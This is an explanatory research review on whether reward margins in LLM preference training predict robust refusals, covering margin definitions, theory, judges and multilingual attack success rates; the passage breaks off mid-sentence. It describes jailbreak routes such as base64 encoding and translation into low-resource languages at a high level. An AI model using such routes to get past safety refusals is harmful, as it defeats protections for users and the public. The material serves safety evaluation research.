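# Do larger reward margins between safe and unsafe completions predict robustness?

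## Reward margins, log-probability margins and what robustness means

A reward margin is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. In safety training, one answer refuses a harmful request or handles it safely, and the other gives the harmful help. Developers train the model until the safe answer scores higher, and the margin measures how much higher. It is easy to compute because both answers already exist and nobody has to judge new ones. Testing whether a model will refuse unfamiliar harmful requests, in other languages or under deliberate attack, takes far more work, and researchers disagree on how to count the results. It would therefore be useful if a wide margin predicted robust refusals. Whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of margin and the kind of robustness, because the literature uses both words for several different things.

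Both margins are computed from preference pairs, each of which is one prompt with two completions, one marked as preferred by human raters or another model. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbor's email account, a model might produce a two-sentence refusal (the safe completion) and a page of instructions (the unsafe completion).

### From a preference to a loss

Most training on such pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every completion y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y). With y_s for the safe completion and y_u for the unsafe one, the probability that a rater prefers the safe one is

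$$P(y_s \succ y_u \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_s)}}{e^{r(x,y_s)} + e^{r(x,y_u)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_u)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 5 more than 99%. (Whether such percentages match how often the preferred completion really is better is a matter of calibration, and nothing in the formula guarantees it.) Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning of its own. Only differences within one prompt do.

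A reward model learns these scores. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers train it by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_s) − r(x, y_u)) over a collection of pairs. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the language model to produce completions that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.

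Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They began with a known result about that second stage. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible language model π satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the score, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

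$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}\right)$$

The language model now also serves as the reward model. Each pair influences training less as its margin grows. The loss depends only on the margin, so it falls when the safe completion becomes more probable, but also when both completions become less probable and the unsafe one drops faster. Researchers call this second pattern likelihood displacement.

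### Four margins on one pair

Papers in this literature use "margin" or "gap" for at least four different quantities. The following example shows how much they can differ. A safe completion has 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and an unsafe completion has 100. The model gives the safe completion a log-probability of −20 and the unsafe one −60. The reference model gives them −22 and −58. The parameter β is 0.1.

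| Margin | Formula | On this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward margin | $r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_u)$, from a separate reward model | not fixed by these numbers |
| Log-probability margin | $\log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi(y_u \mid x)$ | −20 + 60 = 40 |
| Length-normalized margin | $\frac{\log \pi(y_s \mid x)}{\lvert y_s \rvert} - \frac{\log \pi(y_u \mid x)}{\lvert y_u \rvert}$ | −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4 |
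| Implicit reward margin | $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}$ | 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 |

The log-probability margin makes the model look extremely safe, because the refusal is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as the harmful text. Most of that difference comes from length, since the harmful text has 80 more tokens and each one multiplies its probability by a number below one. The harmful text has the higher typical token probability, 55% against 37% for the refusal, so the length-normalized margin is negative. The implicit margin of 0.4 corresponds to a preference probability of about 60%, which mildly favors the refusal.

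The implicit margin measures how much preference training has changed the log-probability margin. The reference model already had a log-probability margin of 36 on this pair, and training added only 4. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the DPO loss with separate terms for the model's own log-ratio and the reference model's. They distinguish ranking accuracy (whether the preferred completion is more probable than the other) from reward accuracy (whether its probability has risen more, relative to the reference model). They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample from the model, not from the ratio. Just before preference training begins, a model is identical to its reference model, so its implicit margin is zero on every pair, however reliably it refuses.

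It isn't obvious which of the other margins comes closest to behavior. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a variant of DPO that trains on the length-normalized margin, argue for the average because it approximates the quantity that guides generation, and because summed log-probabilities penalize long texts. The argument is partly persuasive for safety data, where refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long, so a log-probability margin can be wide just because of the difference in length. However, Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. Sampling follows the full product of token probabilities. But on the example pair that product is about two in a billion even for the safe completion, so either text would almost never appear in practice. Whether the user gets a refusal depends on the total probability of all the ways to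 refuse compared with all the ways to comply, and a preference pair contains only one example of each.

These margins also disagree in real models. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, which pushes up the implicit margin, the preferred completion had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair on which a reward model gave an explicit margin of 6.2 and the language model an implicit margin of −5.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these margins correspond to 99.8% confidence in one completion and 99.6% confidence in the other. The reward model had scored a wrong answer above the correct one. This case does not seem to be exceptional. *Less is More* (2025), a study of how to select preference data, found only a weak correlation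 between explicit and implicit margins, while the implicit margins of a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed closely. If explicit and implicit margins were noisy measurements of the same quantity, we would expect the noise to differ more between the two models.

All of these pairs came from general chat data, but they are reason enough to check which formula any claim about "the reward margin" is based on.

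### What studies call robustness

In its weakest sense, robustness means ranking unseen pairs correctly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this as accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the preferred completion has the higher score, with ties counting half. The test doesn't require a model to generate anything, and a model that ranks well may still generate badly. In one experiment, the researchers trained language models, through the implicit reward, to tell Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start) from other orderings of the points. The models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but could not generate a single valid cycle. The researchers explain this by showing that an implicit margin of δ can hold on every pair while the total probability of correct answers rises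 by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With the example's margin of 0.4 and β of 0.1, that factor is about 55, so correct answers that started with a probability of one in a trillion would still be very unlikely.

Robustness can mean that a model refuses new harmful requests that are not disguised, which is a claim about its behavior. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) train models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety pairs, and test them first on held-out requests from that collection and then on four other sets, including HarmBench. The second test, which they call domain shift, uses requests that differ in topic and style but are not disguised. The paper also uses "robustness to noisy supervision" to mean that a training method still works when up to 40% of the preference labels are reversed. This is a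 strength of the training method and has no direct bearing on how the finished model responds to an unfamiliar prompt.

A model that refuses harmful requests in English may still answer them in other languages. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on multilingual safety training, tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful questions. It reports that the attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% of the time when the same questions were translated into Swahili.

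Robustness can also mean refusing harmful questions when an adversary uses jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) represents a jailbreak as a function J that turns a harmful question q into a prompt p = J(q). A robust model refuses p as it refuses q. J may be a hand-made trick such as encoding the question in base64, a rewrite by another language model, or a string that an optimization program has found by trial and error. A model that resists one of these kinds of jailbreak can still fail against another.

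Robustness can also mean persistence, which is whether refusals survive further fine-tuning, possibly on harmless data. In this case the weights change, but the prompt can stay the same. Yang and colleagues' training method addresses a similar problem by guarding against small worst-case changes to the weights, though these are much milder than a new round of training.

### Attack success rate, refusal rate and the judge

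Most evidence about behavior is reported as one of two percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, altered or plain, on which a judge decides that the model complied. The word "attack" can be misleading. For example, Zhao and colleagues report an ASR for the translated questions above, which they put to the models directly. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after preference training meant to teach refusal.

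The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be off topic, garbled, or compliant in tone but useless in content. Studies classify such replies differently. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as failed only if the model gives a meaningful refusal, so an irrelevant answer raises the ASR. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a success, so even a reply rated 4 does not raise the ASR. An ASR of 20% in both papers would therefore not mean that the models are equally safe. Counting irrelevant replies as successes also makes it harder to study margins. A model with poor Swahili will tend to write irrelevant replies in Swahili, and it may well assign unreliable probabilities to Swahili text too. Poor language skill could then produce both a narrow margin and a high ASR, with safety training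 having little to do with either.

The judge matters at least as much as the convention. The simplest kind looks for stock phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the keyword judge labels a reply a successful jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, is not an error or block message from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. It therefore counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance, and a reply that apologizes and then helps as a refusal. Such errors can greatly distort results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. For attacks in low-resource languages, keyword matching gave a mean ASR of 96.0%, while a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions to score how specific and convincing the harmful help was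 gave 2.7%. A list of English refusal phrases cannot recognize gibberish or a refusal in another language, which probably explains much of the gap.

Trained judges also give conflicting results, sometimes even on the direction of an effect. Yang and colleagues scored every model with two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and one from Nvidia. On HarmBench, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.5% for the untuned LLaMA-3-8B to 41.0% for the DPO-trained version according to MD-Judge, but rose from 23.5% to 28.5% according to Nvidia's classifier. A study that correlated margins with ASR across those two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which classifier it used.

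Human labels give some idea of which automated judges to trust. Mu compared six judges with human verdicts. The best, JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores each, agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 replies. On a harder set without outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that human raters disagreed with about a third of the successes it counted. Such false positives inflate the ASR. The number of attempts also affects the ASR, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that comparisons give every attack the same number of responses.

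### Predicting what, and from which pairs

Larger margins might predict robustness across prompts, checkpoints or models. Within one model, the requests with narrow margins might be the ones on which it fails. Across checkpoints, the saved copies of one model at successive points in its training, refusals might hold up better as the margin grows. Across models, those with wider average margins might be safer. Evidence for one of these relationships does not establish the others.

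Comparisons between models are the most useful to a developer but the hardest to make fairly, because the units differ. Reward models have arbitrary scales, so Razin, Lin and their colleagues divide each margin by the standard deviation of the rewards before comparing them. Implicit margins depend on β and on a reference model that outsiders often do not have. Log-probability margins depend on the length of the completions. Comparisons between checkpoints of a single run avoid most of these problems if the pairs stay the same.

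The choice of pairs matters just as much. DPO is designed to widen the margin on its training pairs, so a wide margin there mostly shows that the optimization worked. Held-out pairs from the same collection are a better test. Pairs of on-policy completions, which the model under test generates itself, are probably better still because they resemble what it will write for users. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized model's outputs. A margin on a fixed dataset does not measure that gap.

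The strict question is whether a wider margin goes with a lower attack success rate (ASR) when prompts are changed in a specified way. Answering it requires specifying the kind of margin, measuring it on pairs the model has not trained on, and scoring ASR with a judge whose errors are known. Arguably, the margin should also add information beyond the ASR on plain English requests. Otherwise, it only estimates that ASR with less effort.

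Researchers disagree about whether larger reward margins predict robustness. Zhao and colleagues think they do, and use the length-normalized margin to measure how safe a model is in each language. *HPS* (2025) also argues that a larger margin means less harmful output, given a fixed reward for the preferred completion. Wang and colleagues disagree, because the training pairs that their models separated most easily left those models more open to attack. A third view is that only some margins predict robustness. Zhao and colleagues lean this way too, since they reject the implicit margin in favor of the length-normalized one. The clearest evidence for this view comes from Razin and Lin's team, who tested implicit and explicit rewards on pairs of agreeing and disagreeing answers. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit rewards stayed at 100% accuracy while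 the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

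## Why margin theory gives reason to expect generalization

The idea that a wide margin should carry over to new inputs comes from the theory of classifiers. A two-class classifier scores both classes and picks the one with the higher score. Its margin on an example is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. A reward model is a classifier in this sense, and the reward margin is its classification margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training example, and to boosting, which tends to widen margins across the training set. Intuitively, a decision made by a wide margin should survive small changes to the input or the training set.

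### Margins in neural networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned the intuition into a theorem about deep networks. Without logarithmic factors, and in roughly the form that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives it, the bound is

$$\text{error on new inputs} \le \text{ramp}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} \prod_{d=1}^{D}\|W_d\|_2 \left(\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(\frac{\|W_d\|_{2,1}}{\|W_d\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\right)$$

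Here γ is a threshold for the margin, n is the number of training examples, and B is a cap on the size of the inputs. The term ramp_γ is the average of a penalty over the training set. The penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a margin of at least γ, and between 0 and 1 for a right decision with a smaller margin. The norm ‖W_d‖₂ is the largest factor by which layer d can stretch a vector, and the last factor depends on the shape of the weight matrices but not on their scale. If γ is large and nearly all training examples have margins of at least γ, both terms are small and the network must do well on new inputs from the same source.

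The bound needs the product of norms because margins can grow without changing the error. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger but changes no decisions, so the error stays the same. A bound with γ alone would still shrink tenfold, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* rejects such a bound as invalid for this reason. When the bound includes the product of norms, the larger norm cancels the larger margin. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derives the same type of bound differently, from how much a network's output can change when its weights change slightly.

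For networks of practical size, the right-hand side is usually far above 100%, so these bounds are more useful for identifying what affects generalization than as numerical guarantees. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained many image classifiers and tried to predict the gap between training and test accuracy from the distances of training images to the decision boundary, measured at several layers. On two standard image collections, the predictions closely tracked the real gaps. The method needed margins normalized for scale, and using the whole distribution of margins worked better than using only the smallest one. However, the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

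A different guarantee covers changes to a single input, which is closer to what people mean by resisting an attack. Suppose the margin M(x) cannot change by more than L for each unit of distance that the input moves. L is then a Lipschitz constant, and

$$|M(x) - M(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

so nobody can flip the decision without moving the input by at least M(x)/L. With a margin of 5 and L = 10, every input within a distance of 0.5 gets the same decision. With L = 100 the safe radius is 0.05. Multiplying the last layer by ten raises M and L together and leaves the radius alone, so again only the normalized margin means anything. The guarantee is attractive because it holds against any change within the radius, however cleverly someone chose it. But it requires a distance between prompts, for example between their token embeddings, and a paraphrase or a translation can lie a long way off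 by that measure.

The reward margins people report after preference training are not normalized this way. With the same language model and reference model, an implicit margin of 0.4 at β = 0.1 would be 4 at β = 1, and classical theory gives no reason to trust the larger value more.

### How training on one pair moves the margin on another

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, follow each pair's implicit margin through DPO training rather than bounding the error of a finished network. To make this tractable, they assume that every completion is a single token and that training changes only the model's last matrix, W. This matrix turns the prompt's internal features g(x), a vector of a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token.

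The log-probability of a token is its score minus a term that is the same for all tokens. That term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. Let e_s be the vector with a 1 at the safe token and zeros elsewhere, e_u the same for the unsafe token, and W₀ the reference model's matrix. The implicit margin is then

$$r(x) = \beta\,(e_s - e_u)^\top (W - W_0)\, g(x)$$

Following the slope of the DPO loss over N training pairs, W changes at a rate of

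$$\tau \frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\,(e_{s,i} - e_{u,i})\, g(x_i)^\top$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Putting this into the formula for the margin gives the growth of the margin r̃ on any pair, including one that the model never trains on:

$$\tau \frac{d\tilde r}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \underbrace{\sigma(-r_i)}_{\text{weight}}\ \underbrace{(\tilde e_s - \tilde e_u)^\top(e_{s,i} - e_{u,i})}_{\text{token agreement}}\ \underbrace{g(\tilde x)^\top g(x_i)}_{\text{feature similarity}}$$

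Each training pair changes the new pair's margin in proportion to the product of a weight, token agreement and feature similarity. The weight is 0.5 when the training pair's own margin is 0, about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute little more. Token agreement is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token over the same alternative, 0 if they have no token in common, and −2 if one pair's preference is the reverse of the other's. Feature similarity is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly. A training pair with the reverse preference can still increase the new pair's margin if the prompts' features point in opposite directions, because token agreement and feature similarity are then both negative and their product is positive.

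There is reason to expect generalization because training updates affect similar requests in similar ways. If the model learns to refuse a hundred requests for burglary advice, the updates have nearly the same effect on a new request with similar features, so the margin on that request grows too.

### The two theorems

To turn the equation into guarantees, Im and Li assume a particular kind of data. There are K values, such as risk aversion, and each has two groups of prompts, one for statements that express the value and one for statements that oppose it. Each group has Q training prompts, whose features form a Gaussian cloud around a center b + c_k or b − c_k. The main conditions are:

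- The directions c_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to b, a component that all prompts share. The length of b lies between 1/4 and 1/2.
- The clouds are tight. The standard deviation in each dimension is at most 1/(32√Q), and the number of dimensions is at most 5Q.
- Within a group, every prompt has the same preferred and the same rejected token, and different values have few tokens in common.

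Under these conditions, with high probability when Q is large enough, all training margins grow at rates between β²/(8Kτ) and 5β²/(Kτ). Im and Li end their analysis at the time when the faster rate would bring a margin to log 3. By then every training margin lies between about 0.03 and 1.1, so the model ranks every training pair correctly. The rates scale with 1/K because each value's prompts make up only 1/K of the data, and the other prompts barely help its margins grow.

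The other theorem concerns new pairs from the same distribution. At the same moment in training, the share of them with a margin of zero or less is at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

With ten values and 500 prompts per group, this bound is about 75, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 prompts per group, it is 0.4%. Each doubling of the number of values adds only about 35 to the number of prompts each group needs for an error below 5%, which is the logarithmic scaling law in the paper's subtitle.

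The theorem holds with a probability of at least 1 − 8KQ^{9/4} exp(−min(c√Q/5, Q^{3/4}/256)) for some constant c. With ten values, this expression is negative, and so guarantees nothing, until Q passes roughly 160,000. A sharper version in the appendix can be informative at around a thousand prompts if the values share hardly any tokens. The tightness condition is a more serious problem. It limits the average squared distance of a prompt from its group's center to about 0.005, while Im and Li measured 0.227 on real statements whose features they had scaled to an average length of 1. In terms of unsquared distance, real groups seem to be about seven times too wide for the theorem. A related paper, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, drops the assumption of clean labels and derives how the guarantees weaken as mislabeling and uncertainty increase.

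### The persona experiments

The theory might still describe real models when its conditions fail. Im and Li checked this on Anthropic's persona dataset, a collection of statements that express or contradict traits such as agreeableness or a desire to escape human oversight. Each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement. They first examined Llama-3.1-8B, where statements from different personas had very similar features. Subtracting the shared component reduced this similarity to nearly zero, much as the theory assumes.

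They then trained on 90% of each persona's statements and tested on the rest, with between 1 and 16 personas at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, margins grew more slowly as the number of personas rose, and the margins on test statements followed those on training statements. This happened both when only the last layer changed and when the whole model did. For two other models they give the final figures after training all the weights:

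| Personas | Mistral-7B, training margin | Mistral-7B, test error | Qwen3-8B, training margin | Qwen3-8B, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.8% | 0.60 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 3.6% | 0.44 | 9.8% |
| 8 | 1.73 | 5.6% | 0.23 | 18.3% |

Within each model, a narrower training margin goes with more errors on new statements. This is consistent with margin theory, but the number of personas affects both margin and error rate, and each row uses different personas. The pattern does not hold between models. Qwen with one persona had a margin of 0.65 and made no errors, while Mistral with eight personas had a margin of 1.73 and got 5.6% wrong. Both used the same β and learning rate.

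### From correct ranking to safe behavior

The error in the theorem depends only on the sign of the margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.03 counts as a full success, just like a pair with a margin of 10. The guarantee applies at a point where no training margin exceeds 1.1. The theorem therefore shows that in well-clustered data, the margins of unseen pairs have the same sign as those of their neighbors, but it doesn't show that wider margins are better. The final width also depends on the choice of loss. Im and Li note that their equation covers other training methods if one replaces the weight σ(−r). One such method, SLiC, uses a hinge loss, for which the weight drops to zero once the margin reaches 1. A model trained that way could rank every pair correctly with much smaller margins than a DPO model has.

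Zero is also a lenient threshold, since a positive implicit margin means only that the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. Im and Li point out that if no margin exceeds log 3, training cannot reverse the ranking of any pair whose rejected response was more than 3^(1/β) times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 59,000, or a difference of 11 in log-probability. This is large for a single token but modest for whole answers, whose log-probabilities can easily differ by 30 or 40 because of length alone.

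A model can rank completions correctly and still fail to generate the correct one, as Razin, Lin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles showed. The gap between ranking and generation is small in the single-token setting, because raising a token's score directly makes the model more likely to produce it. Real refusals, however, are dozens of tokens long. Im and Li derive the corresponding equation for longer responses, which has extra terms involving the probabilities of other tokens, but they don't prove a guarantee for it.

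The most important restriction for safety is that the result covers only pairs from the training distribution, which Im and Li state plainly as a limitation. Their equation shows what can happen outside that distribution. In the simplest case, all training prompts have the same feature vector of length 1 and the same pair of tokens. The margin on a new prompt with the same two tokens and a feature vector of length 1 is then the training margin multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the training margin is 5, a close paraphrase with a cosine of 0.9 has a margin of 4.5, and a prompt with a cosine of 0.1 has a margin of 0.5. A prompt at a right angle has a margin of 0, so the model is as likely to comply as it was before preference training. At a cosine of −0.2 the margin is −1, and training has made the model more likely to comply.

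In this picture, widening the training margin helps whenever the cosine is positive, but the training time needed rises steeply as the cosine falls. Suppose the reference model favors the unsafe token by 10 in log-probability on the new prompt. With β = 0.1, the new prompt needs a margin above 1 to overcome this. At a cosine of 0.1, the training margin would have to reach 10 instead of 5, which takes about 145 times as long because each pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. At a cosine of 0.05, it takes about three million times as long. Better coverage, meaning training prompts whose features lie closer to the new one, takes far less training than more margin on the old prompts.

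Training all the weights weakens this conclusion, because the features change too and the cosines are not fixed. Real prompts also share a large common component, as the persona data showed, so exact right angles are probably rare and some margin should reach almost any prompt. But that component doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To the extent that refusals spread through it, the model will also start refusing harmless requests, such as how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and a margin computed only on harmful requests would not reveal this. Only measurement can settle how similar the features of a Swahili translation or a jailbreak are to those of the plain English request.

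### A bound with a separate margin for each pair

Chittepu and colleagues offer a more recent bound that applies directly to reward models and does involve the size of the margin. Their training method, DPO-PoP, has a labeler compare two preference pairs and mark the one with the stronger preference. The model must then give the stronger pair a wider margin than the weaker one, so each pair has its own target m_i. For the theory, they assume that the reward is linear, meaning that the margin on a pair is w·ψ, where ψ is the difference between the features of the two completions. With n training pairs, a cap Λ on the length of w and a cap R on the length of ψ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

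$$P(w\cdot\psi \le 0) \le \frac{\hat L}{\log 2} + \frac{2\Lambda R\,A}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}, \qquad A^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i^{-2}$$

The left side is the probability of misranking a new pair, L̂ is a training loss that penalizes margins below their targets m_i, and A is a kind of average of 1/m_i. Raising the targets therefore shrinks the middle term, but it also raises L̂ unless the model can meet them. The product ΛR normalizes the targets here, so scaling up w and the targets together does not tighten the bound.

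Small targets dominate A, so if this theory is a useful guide, the average margin is the wrong summary. For example, with 10,000 pairs, ΛR = 10 and every target equal to 1, the middle term is 0.2. If 100 of those targets are 0.01 instead, the term rises to about 2 and the bound becomes vacuous, although the average target falls by only 1%.

Chittepu and colleagues point out that DPO-PoP breaks the theorem's assumptions because the targets change during training, some targets can be zero, and the examples are not independent, since the same preference appears in many comparisons. They offer the bound only as intuition for the difference between two versions of the method. One version compares every preference with weaker ones, which fills the data with small targets. The other pairs preferences at random, so it has fewer small targets and a better bound.

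The random version produced better answers. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a larger reward model preferred its replies to those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, against 57.8% for the version with many small targets. But on held-out pairs from the training collection, the version with the worse bound ranked 80.0% correctly and the random version only 71.1%. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the bound matters more when the test data differ from the training data. That may be so, but the theorem can't explain it, because it assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. The held-out test is the only comparison close to that setting, and its result is the opposite of what the bound would suggest.

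## Evidence that models with wider margins are safer

Margin theory offers no guarantee for requests in a new language or for jailbreaks, so the case for wide margins depends on measurements. Zhao and colleagues made the most direct ones, comparing margins with attack success rates (ASRs) in six languages. They translated 100 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with Google Translate and computed the average length-normalized margin in each language for three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also gave the models the translated requests, without disguising them, and counted how often the models failed to refuse.

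| Language | Llama-3.1 margin | Llama-3.1 ASR | Gemma-2 margin | Gemma-2 ASR | Qwen2.5 margin | Qwen2.5 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

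In each model, languages with wider margins have lower ASRs, with few exceptions. Zhao and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, but the Spearman rank correlations calculated from their figures are −0.94 for Llama, −1.0 for Gemma and −0.89 for Qwen, where −1 means that one ordering is the exact reverse of the other. With six languages, a correlation of −0.89 or lower would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Across all 18 model-language pairs, the correlation is −0.89. The pattern holds without English, with correlations of −0.90, −1.0 and −0.90 for the three models.

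The points fall into three rough bands by margin. The four points with margins above 1.5 have ASRs of 0% to 13%, the nine between 0.36 and 0.78 have ASRs of 4% to 26%, and the five below 0.3 have ASRs of 50% to 98%. Within the middle band, margin predicts ASR much less well. In Arabic, Gemma and Qwen have almost the same margin (0.76 and 0.78) but ASRs of 4% and 20%. With 100 requests each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

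### Comparing languages and comparing models

These correlations compare languages within one model, and the result is weaker when we compare models within one language. Gemma has a wider margin and a lower ASR than Llama in all six languages. Qwen also has a wider margin than Llama in all six, but its ASR is lower only in Chinese and Korean. Some of these ASR differences are small enough to be chance, such as 13% against 9% in English. Averaged over the languages, Qwen has the widest margin, about 0.9 against 0.8 for Gemma and 0.5 for Llama, but also the highest ASR, 38% against 13% for Gemma and 35% for Llama.

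Irrelevant answers, which count as successful attacks here, explain part of this. Qwen scored 2.4 out of 10 in Swahili on MT-Bench, a test of following ordinary instructions, against 7.8 in English, so its 98% attack success rate (ASR) in Swahili probably reflects confusion more than willingness to help. Without Bengali and Swahili, Qwen's average ASR drops to 16%, which is below Llama's 24% but still more than twice Gemma's 7%. Qwen has a wider average margin than Gemma, so a developer who chose the model with the widest average margin would not have chosen the safest of the three.

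The 18 points are also weaker evidence than 18 independent observations would be, because the languages come in almost the same order in all three models. English, Chinese and Arabic have the widest margins, then Korean, then Bengali and Swahili. The results from the three models are therefore closer to one observation of six languages than to three independent ones, and anything else that varies between languages in the same way would correlate with ASR about as well.

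The amount of training text in each language is an obvious possible confounder, since poor language skill could cause both a narrow margin and a high ASR. But the table gives some evidence that the margin measures more than language skill. Zhao and colleagues class Chinese as a high-resource language and Arabic as a medium-resource one, yet in Llama and Gemma, Arabic has both the wider margin and the lower ASR. However, three resource classes are a crude measure, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much Arabic safety data went into these models.

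English margins may also be wide for a reason that has little to do with safety. A model tends to give high probability to its own wording, and in the pairs that Zhao and colleagues used for training, the model itself wrote the English refusals that serve as safe completions. The refusals in the other languages are machine translations of those. The table probably uses the same pairs, since Llama's English average is 1.58 in both. The model's higher probability for its own wording could exaggerate the gap between English and the other five languages, but it can't explain the order among those five.

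Replacing the dataset's own preferred completions was justified. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82% of the preferred completions were unsafe, because the annotators had only marked the safer of two answers. Margins on the raw pairs would therefore often be between two harmful answers.

The correlation also depends on how the margin is calculated. Zhao and colleagues computed the implicit margin on the same pairs, with β = 1 and each model's base version as the reference model. Its rank correlations with ASR are +0.43, −0.26 and +0.09. Llama's widest implicit margin is in Bengali, where its ASR is 55%. Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to length, the mismatch between the implicit margin and the probabilities that govern generation, and the choice of reference model, since the companies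 have not released the checkpoints from just before preference training. Because they dropped the reference model and added length normalization at the same time, their comparison doesn't show which change matters.

### Training a model to have wider margins

A correlation between languages cannot rule out that the amount of training text drives both quantities. Changing the margins of one model and testing it again is a better way to find out. Zhao and colleagues did this with a training method they call MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization. Its loss is

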